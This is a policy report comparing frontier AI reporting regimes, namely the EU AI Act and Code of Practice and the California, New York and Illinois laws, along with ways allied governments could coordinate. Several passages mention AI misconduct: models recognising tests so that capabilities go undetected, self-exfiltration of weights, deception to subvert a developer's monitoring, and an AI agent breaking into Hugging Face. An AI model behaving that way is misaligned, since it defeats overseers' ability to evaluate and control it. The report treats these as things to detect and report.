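# Coordinating the reporting and oversight of frontier AI among allied countries

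## What developers report, and the ways governments can coordinate

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and producing images, whereas older AI systems did one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Nobody can measure those risks before a model exists, so lawmakers usually go by the computing power used to train it. An executive order that US President Joe Biden signed in 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from genetic sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*,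 2025), but computing power remains the usual measure.

The developer (the company that trains a model) knows far more about it than any government does. Policymakers have limited access to information on how developers test and monitor their models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Governments have responded with reporting regimes, which are binding or voluntary rules on what developers tell a government or the public, when, and in what form. The European Union requires reports under its AI Act, several American states have passed their own laws, and the G7 group of large democracies has a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima reporting framework.

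These regimes are national or regional, but the models cross borders in two ways. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and sell access over the internet, and can then still repair a safeguard or cut off a user. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can copy and run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest, because users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and nobody can recall the copies. Either way, a model can harm people in a country whose government had no part in testing it and received no report about it.

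### Four kinds of report

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. In most frameworks, the developer makes conditional promises. For example, it may promise to tighten security and monitor use in real time if tests find that a model could give novices meaningful help in making biological or chemical weapons. Regulators and the public want these documents so that they can hold companies to their promises. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Companies need not use the same risk scale. Meta sorted risks into moderate, high and critical, and promised to stop development if a risk was critical, while the chipmaker Nvidia scored models from one to five. Few outsiders have checked whether companies keep their promises, and no standard audit exists. California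 now requires large developers to publish their frameworks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the California law as the first US state statute aimed at frontier developers.

Model reports and test reports describe what a particular model can do, how it performed in safety evaluations, and what happened when testers deliberately tried to make it misbehave (red-teaming). Many developers publish a short version called a model card. Howell and Ifayemi, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, name three audiences for these documents: regulators, companies that build products on the model, and the wider public. Testing institutes, the government bodies that evaluate AI models, can also use them, especially before release, when the developer can still add a safeguard or hold the model back. However, a good test result is weaker evidence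 of safety than it used to be, because models have become better at telling a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

In an incident report, a developer tells an authority that something has already gone wrong. EU law calls this a "serious incident", while the laws of California, New York and Illinois use "critical safety incident". The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this formal, one-way notice from companies' ongoing exchange of safety knowledge and from the work of containing an incident. A regulator wants the notice so that it can oversee the developer and, where necessary, warn others.

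Proposals differ on how much should count as an incident. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report near misses, in which no harm occurred. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of those to voluntary channels, because too many minor reports can obscure the serious ones and short deadlines can produce unreliable accounts. The Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would have to do the reporting, so they have a reason to want a narrow requirement. Their practical point is still fair for any agency with a small staff.

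Reports of training activity or computing power can reach a government before there is a model to test. Biden's order required developers to tell the federal government about the training of powerful models, about who owned and held the weights, and about red-team results. Security agencies and regulators can use these reports to see which companies are approaching a new level of capability and to prepare evaluations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out a sequence of national rules tied to computing power, starting with risk assessments before large training runs and later adding usage reports and audits of data centres. Reports on training and computing power are probably the hardest of the four kinds to share between governments, because they show what a company plans to build.

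### An early proposal on who should receive what

The 2024 paper by Kolt and colleagues remains a useful statement of what developers should report and to whom. Three of its ten authors worked on it while at Google DeepMind. The paper proposes reporting as a way to make risks better known, push developers towards safer practice, and give policymakers enough information to write sensible rules. Its plan sorts information by sensitivity and sends each category to a different audience.

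| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and coming training runs, computing power, training data, model design, expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, monitoring, security standards, internal review | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

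A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. An incident report passed to competitors would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's design, data and training methods. Kolt and colleagues concede that safety information is not always clearly distinct from commercially sensitive information, since a new technique for making a model follow its instructions is both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

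The paper predicts that developers will be reluctant to report, because they would fear for their trade secrets and reputations and might hand evidence to people suing them. A duty to disclose test results could even lead a company to test less. For a voluntary scheme, the paper suggests removing companies' names from reports that go to competitors, and taking a deposit from each developer that would be returned if it took part in good faith. A law could go further by protecting developers from liability for honest reports and penalizing false ones. The paper leaves open whether a report should be due a fixed number of days before or after release, or when a model passes a capability threshold.

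Under the plan by Kolt and colleagues, government agencies that receive reports need secure systems, technical skill, the legal authority to act and enough independence to act impartially. Kolt and colleagues named American and British agencies as examples but did not work out how one country would pass a report to another. A foreign regulator would need to meet the same four requirements, and a developer has fewer ways to check whether it does.

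### Five forms of coordination

The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* defines regulatory co-operation as any formal or informal arrangement between countries to work together on designing, monitoring or enforcing rules. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sorts these arrangements into 11 categories. Five forms matter most for reports on frontier AI. They appear below from least to most demanding for a government, each illustrated by an imaginary developer that must report to countries A, B and C.

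A shared reporting standard is a common set of definitions, questions or data fields that several jurisdictions use, even where their laws differ. A developer fills in one form and sends it to each government, which keeps its own deadline and penalties. No government gives up any power, but officials must agree on what the terms mean. When Howell and Ifayemi compared eight policy frameworks in 2024, they found few conflicts over documents, mainly because the frameworks gave little detail about the documents' form and content. They expected inconsistencies to appear as the frameworks became more detailed, and advised governments to agree early on which models the rules should cover.

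Goodwill between officials is seldom enough for regulators to exchange confidential information such as trade secrets and personal data. When the developer reports an incident to country A, A's regulator passes the report to countries B and C under an arrangement that obliges them to keep it confidential. APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, recommends informal exchange as a way to build trust that takes few resources and that any participant can easily leave. But it also cautions that a regulator may need new legal authority before it can help a foreign counterpart.

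Under substituted compliance, a regulator accepts a company's compliance with another jurisdiction's rule in place of compliance with its own. B lets the developer submit the safety report it has already filed under A's law, while A and C still require reports under their own laws. B must first decide whether A's regime is good enough. IOSCO (2015), the international association of securities regulators, describes the usual method. The regulator identifies the outcomes its own rules achieve, chooses evidence that would show whether the foreign regime achieves them too, then gathers and assesses that evidence. Many regulators do not compare the rules line by line.

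Australia, for example, exempted foreign financial firms from needing a local licence if they served only wholesale clients and came from a sufficiently equivalent regime. At the time of IOSCO's report, 638 firms relied on the exemption. Australia also required an effective cooperation arrangement with the home regulator, so this form of coordination tends to depend on exchanging information. An AI regulator would so far have little evidence for judging whether another country's regime is equivalent. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws had affected companies' practices.

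Under mutual recognition, two or more jurisdictions agree to accept each other's assessments or certificates. If countries A, B and C agree that an evaluation by any one of their testing institutes counts in all three, a developer goes through one evaluation instead of three. Since 2008, a company offering securities in Australia or New Zealand has been able to use its home disclosure document in the other country. IOSCO reports that over the next five years or so, companies made 1,035 offers from Australia into New Zealand and 80 the other way. In a survey of ten firms, those that could quantify their savings put them between about 55% and 95%.

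Few countries outside the EU and that pair of neighbours recognise another country's whole rulebook. Most agreements cover only testing and certification, and the OECD finds that they work only where rules are already similar and regulators trust one another. The OECD's own system for accepting chemical safety data across borders saves more than €309 million a year, but chemists had test methods they could share, and AI evaluators still disagree about theirs.

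The most demanding option for governments is a joint body. A, B and C set up a common agency, which assesses the developer's reports on behalf of all three. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would start by evaluating frontier models and work up to monitoring compliance and running trial inspections of data centres. Such an agency needs money, staff and a legal mandate, and its members must accept some decisions they would not have made alone.

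Countries can combine these forms, and often do. Regulators that recognise each other's tests may still want a common form for incidents.

### The case for coordinating, and the case against

Coordination cuts duplicated work. A company that operates across borders pays to find out which rules apply, adapt to them, and prove its compliance to each government. The OECD cites a 2018 estimate that differences between national rules cost financial institutions 5 to 10% of annual turnover, though the estimate comes from accountancy and business associations and reflects firms' perceptions. This saving is probably a minor reason to coordinate on frontier AI, because few companies train such models and the largest can afford compliance staff. Regulators may gain more than developers, since skilled evaluators are scarce and, with coordination, three institutes need not repeat the same test.

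Speed of warning is important, and *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to two precedents. The International Health Regulations require countries to report signs of a disease outbreak within set times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that officials need not negotiate meanings during a crisis. AI has no equally established reporting rules or vocabulary. Mengesha argues that organisations that plan their responses separately may duplicate effort, adopt incompatible procedures, or neglect a danger that each assumes another will handle. AI incidents are also harder to classify than reactor accidents, which makes these precedents harder to adapt.

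Separate regimes can also leave gaps in the law itself. One law may cover a model that another omits, and a company may choose to operate where the duties are lightest, which Faveri and colleagues call regulatory venue shopping. Common definitions would make these gaps visible, but governments would still have to change their laws to close them.

The same process can lower standards. Countries that must agree on one text may settle for whatever the least demanding of them will accept. Howell and Ifayemi, who favour alignment, warn against this "lowest common denominator". Recognition has a similar risk, because a developer can file its report under the easiest regime and present it everywhere else. A shared standard avoids much of this problem if each country can still ask additional questions.

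Governments also lose some control over their own rules. A common rule may suit no member exactly, and changing it requires everyone's consent. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises two concerns for Britain that also apply to other countries without large AI companies. Developers might leave Britain's fairly small market if its rules were onerous, and Washington might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach. Acting with allies gives a small country more weight, but also ties it to partners who may be in a dispute with the United States.

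Each additional recipient makes a report more likely to leak. A leaked training plan helps a competitor, and a leaked evaluation of biological capabilities could help someone trying to make a weapon. Anonymizing or shortening reports reduces this risk but also makes them less useful, since another government may need the missing details to find the same fault.

Finally, governments may agree too soon on rules that turn out to be poor. Bengio and colleagues write that in AI policy generally, early action can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. International agreement makes this dilemma harder, because a text that many countries have signed is harder to correct than one country's regulation. Mengesha counters that if the first serious accident might be catastrophic and fast, countries cannot build the capacity to coordinate by trial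 and error, as the nuclear and health regimes did over decades. APEC suggests informal cooperation for fast-moving fields where no common framework exists. Governments can revise such arrangements quickly, but they can also abandon them quickly.

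## The European Union's mandatory reports

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and report to the authorities. The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice details how developers can meet them. Most of the reports go to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Most large American developers have signed the Code, so it gives allied governments a working example of a common set of reports, though it is closely tied to EU law.

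### Which models fall under the rules

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the legal term for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), notes that the AI Office can exempt a developer above the threshold. A country that copied the threshold without these powers to designate and exempt could end up with a different list of models. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code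 of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide are above the threshold.

The Act covers models on the EU market, wherever the developer has its headquarters, but its coverage of models that a company keeps for its own use is less clear. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the Code, writes that models used only for internal AI research fall outside it. He considers this a crucial gap because developers could lose control of a model before releasing it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) is a little stricter. It counts a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service, and it does not extend the exemption for purely internal processes to models with systemic risk. It is still unclear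 whether the Act covers a research model that runs only on servers in California.

### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four duties that Article 55 of the Act imposes on the developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming; assess and reduce systemic risks; track, report and address serious incidents; and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office therefore learns about a model before its release, though the notice contains much less than the training reports that Biden's order required.

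Article 55 does not specify what an evaluation must contain or set a deadline in days for an incident report. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does both. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into three kinds of document: a safety framework, a model report and incident reports.

In the framework, a developer defines measurable levels of capability for each major risk and describes the safeguards each level would require. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached, and explain whether governments have a say in its decisions to proceed. The forecast could give regulators months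 of warning. But each company defines its own levels, as AI Frontiers points out, so two developers with identical test results could report different levels of risk.

The developer must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year. If a model's risks are unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Where necessary, it must also restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

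The model report applies the framework to one model and is due by the time the model goes on the market. The developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report contains all the test results that bear on the risks, explains how the testers obtained them, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues also require at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The developer must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

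These reports come late for a government that wants to test a model before release. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline, provided it sends the justification and notice of any major technical changes without delay.

A developer may redact parts of a model report only where a national security law that binds it requires the redaction. American law could therefore keep a passage from the AI Office, and an arrangement between the EU and the United States would have to address this. The public gets only a summary of the framework and the model report, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Act's confidentiality article requires the AI Office to protect the full documents, so a foreign government with no arrangement of its own can read only any published summary.

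### Serious incidents and the deadlines for reporting them

The Act defines a serious incident by its harm. The wording in Springlex (2024), an online copy of the law, covers an incident or malfunction that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious damage to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
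- serious damage to property or the environment

The Code sets the deadline for a first report according to the harm, counting from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
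| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer must report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, directly or indirectly. The five-day rule covers theft of the weights by outsiders and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control.

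A developer thus has twice as long to report a death as a theft of weights, probably because a quick warning after a theft can still help before anyone has used the stolen model. Suppose a developer finds on 1 March that an intruder has probably copied its weights. It must send a first report by 6 March, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It will be difficult to decide when such a theft is resolved, because nobody can recall the copies.

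The legal basis for the five-day rule is also weaker than for the other rules. The Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own wording. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until someone uses them to cause harm. The AI Office might reply that the theft is itself serious damage to property. An ally that wants early warning of stolen weights would do better to list weight theft as a reportable incident in its own law.

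On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports. Its fields follow the list of information in the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Code requires seven items in the first report:

1. the start and end dates of the incident
2. the harm and the people affected
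3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available material on the model's part in the incident
6. the developer's response
7. anything that the developer recommends the authorities do

Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that contributed and any safeguard that failed. They also describe related patterns the developer has noticed, such as data on near misses, which do not need reports of their own. If the developer does not yet know something, it records that in the report.

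According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission aimed for consistent and transparent reporting. Regulators elsewhere could use most of the template's fields unchanged. The categories of harm would be harder to adopt because one depends on EU fundamental rights law.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that the principle has not yet been shown to work in practice.

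### Reports on high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus

Article 73 also requires reports of serious incidents, but it covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses, such as identifying people by their faces. The company that sells the system must report, usually to a national authority, even if another company trained the model inside it. The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days are much like the Code's, but Article 73 lacks the Code's 5-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. One event can trigger both articles, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* advises companies subject to both to align their reporting processes where possible.

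In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) tried to follow the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents wherever possible. The guidance does not cover Article 55, so this alignment effort does not extend to the reports on frontier models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so Article 73 will apply to little until they take effect. Article 55 did not change.

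The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For example, a developer that sells a high-risk recruitment tool running on its own model will report incidents to the AI Office. The Office must promptly forward the relevant information to the authority in the member state where the developer or its legal representative is based. For systems under its sole supervision, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It may use the information it collects with these powers only for the purposes of the Act, which could limit what it shares with regulators abroad.

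### Enforcement and the companies that signed

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

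The AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions, and has few staff to do more. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Researchers and campaigners urged it to use its powers early, days after an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Pressure from Washington discourages early enforcement. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of robbing American companies. AI Frontiers also doubts that fines would deter developers that already spend far more than they earn.

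The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and France's Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta, many of them too small to train a model with systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

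Article 55 binds a developer whether or not it has signed the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that hasn't signed must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta therefore has to give the AI Office comparable information but can choose the form, which makes its reports harder to compare with other companies' reports.

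For signatories, the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the Code. But the Omnibus states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that regulators would presume a company that followed the Code to be complying with the law, which was wrong or is at least no longer true. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, which is a risk for any foreign regulator that accepts a signature in place of its own requirements.

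### Do EU rules become the world's rules?

Companies sometimes apply EU rules everywhere because running two systems costs more than running one. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, and the usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Allied governments have a practical interest in whether developers will follow the Code worldwide, because other countries would then get much of its protection without passing a law.

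*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* sets out both sides of the argument over whether the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did. Christoph (2026) doubts that it will. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no financial reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. The second set of documents costs little compared with training the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the law may eventually require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those changes early enough.

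Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code already does this. Its safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and making a different model for each market would be expensive. Signatories would therefore treat the Code as their worldwide standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety and security chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations elsewhere.

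The text of the Code supports Iradukunda for some measures and Christoph for others. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data or trains the model to refuse certain requests, users in Canada or Japan benefit too, unless the developer trains a second version. Protecting the weights also benefits other countries, since a thief who copies them in one country can use them in any other. The developer also has to test for dangerous capabilities only once. But the Code's examples of safeguards also include filters on a model's inputs and outputs and limits on who may use it. A developer that serves its model over the internet can set these country by country. It could also release a model later in Europe than elsewhere, or not release it there at all.

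Iradukunda's argument is probably the stronger one for the most expensive safeguards, but only for companies that follow the Code. Politics could weaken the argument further. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* also reports the researcher Anton Leicht's view that EU technology rules spread abroad while few people paid attention to them, and that this is no longer the case. Comparing one model's safeguards inside and outside the EU would provide better evidence than either side's reasoning about costs.

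Christoph's argument is more convincing for the reports themselves. A developer has no commercial reason to send Ottawa or Tokyo the model report it wrote for the AI Office, even if the model and its safeguards are identical in all three places. Few other governments can demand an equivalent report. Of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping study, which leaves out the United States and China, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

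## American state laws that can defer to a federal rule

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to report on safety, although most of the largest developers are American. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, each with a clause that lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. These are substituted compliance clauses written for AI, and a country could adapt their wording to accept another country's reports.

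### The federal duty that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order allowed the Commerce Department to require developers to report on training, model weights and red-team results. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule to make these reports routine. Developers training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, or planning to within six months, would have notified the department every quarter and then had 30 days to answer its questions. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have reported.

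President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The revocation removed a possible source of early warning for allied governments, because no other federal office was entitled to advance notice of a training run.

The Trump administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A large budget bill included a ban on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened some states' federal funding. New York's governor signed her state's frontier AI law eight days later, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

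### Three laws with almost the same text

California passed the first of these laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature had by then passed a much tougher bill, which banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced most of this with California's wording, and she signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's bill, SB 315, then used the same text and added an audit requirement. It passed the state's House 110–0 and its Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

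The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
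| "Large" developers, with extra duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
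| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

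All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

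A catastrophic risk must meet two conditions. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy over $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists these conditions as alternatives, which would make the definition much wider than it is.

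These triggers leave out much that a developer must report in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice requires a first report of stolen weights within five days, but the three states require one only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. SB 53 is inconsistent here, because its chapter on whistleblowers also covers a theft of weights that causes only loss of property.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state. That is right overall, but the states' fourth reporting trigger is an important exception. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed, because the deception shows a dangerous tendency. The EU defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so the AI Office might learn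 of the same behaviour only from the developer's next model report.

The states also require reports on internal use, which the AI Act may not cover. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. These summaries could be more useful to an allied government than the incident reports, since incidents as the states define them should be rare.

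Illinois's main addition is an annual outside audit. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York included outside evaluation in their bills but removed it before the governors signed them. Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework and the law's other transparency rules. The auditor does not have to test the model, so another country could not use the audit in place of its own safety evaluation.

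The three states adopted common definitions by copying text, without a treaty or a joint committee. Dunne thinks they did so deliberately, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a common regulatory model. Allied legislatures could copy the text too. The states still require separate reports, however, and their deadlines differ. A developer must notify New York and Illinois within 72 hours of learning of an incident, and California within 15 days. All three states' forms require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use, so a developer can probably write one report and send it to all three.

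On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations to expand California's incident reports, require independent safety tests, and let the state order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If California adopts them and the other states do not, its law will move away from the template the three laws share.

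### How a state can stand aside for a federal rule

SB 53 sets out the substitution in steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents. Its standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. The office may then adopt a regulation that designates the federal rule as a substitute.
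3. A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the office.
4. From then on, California treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section for as long as it meets the federal standard.
5. If the developer breaches the federal standard, it also breaches California law, and the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.
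6. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration, or when the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

The fifth step gives the clause much of its value. Because even a guidance document can qualify, a standard that the federal government treats as voluntary could become enforceable in California against any developer that had chosen it. The sixth step protects the state against a federal reversal like the one in January 2025. If California had designated a rule under Biden's order, it could have returned developers to its own 15-day deadline once the rule was gone.

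One weakness of the clause is that a federal rule can qualify even if it does not require the developer to report to California. The developer could then report only to the federal government, and California would learn of the incident only if federal officials chose to share the report.

New York corrected this by requiring a developer that uses a federal substitute to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. Its clause otherwise follows California's almost word for word. The state gives up its own reporting deadline and form but still gets the information.

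In California and New York, a federal rule can replace only the state's rules on incident reports. In Illinois, it can replace the whole Act, including the safety framework and the audit, but the conditions are stricter. The federal rule must mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The Illinois agency "shall" designate rules that qualify, while the other two states use "may". Illinois does not require copies of the reports.

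Congress has passed no law on incident reports for frontier models, so these clauses remain largely untested. They show how legislators chose to divide the work, but give little indication of how officials would resolve a dispute over whether a federal rule is equivalent to a state's.

### Using the same clause between countries

None of the three clauses covers foreign laws, so a legislature would have to amend its statute to defer to one. A state could probably do this more easily than it could join a mutual recognition agreement. The US Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, but a state can designate a foreign rule without making an agreement. A court could still strike down a designation that interfered with federal foreign policy. An allied national government would face neither limit and would be free to designate the law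 of an American state.

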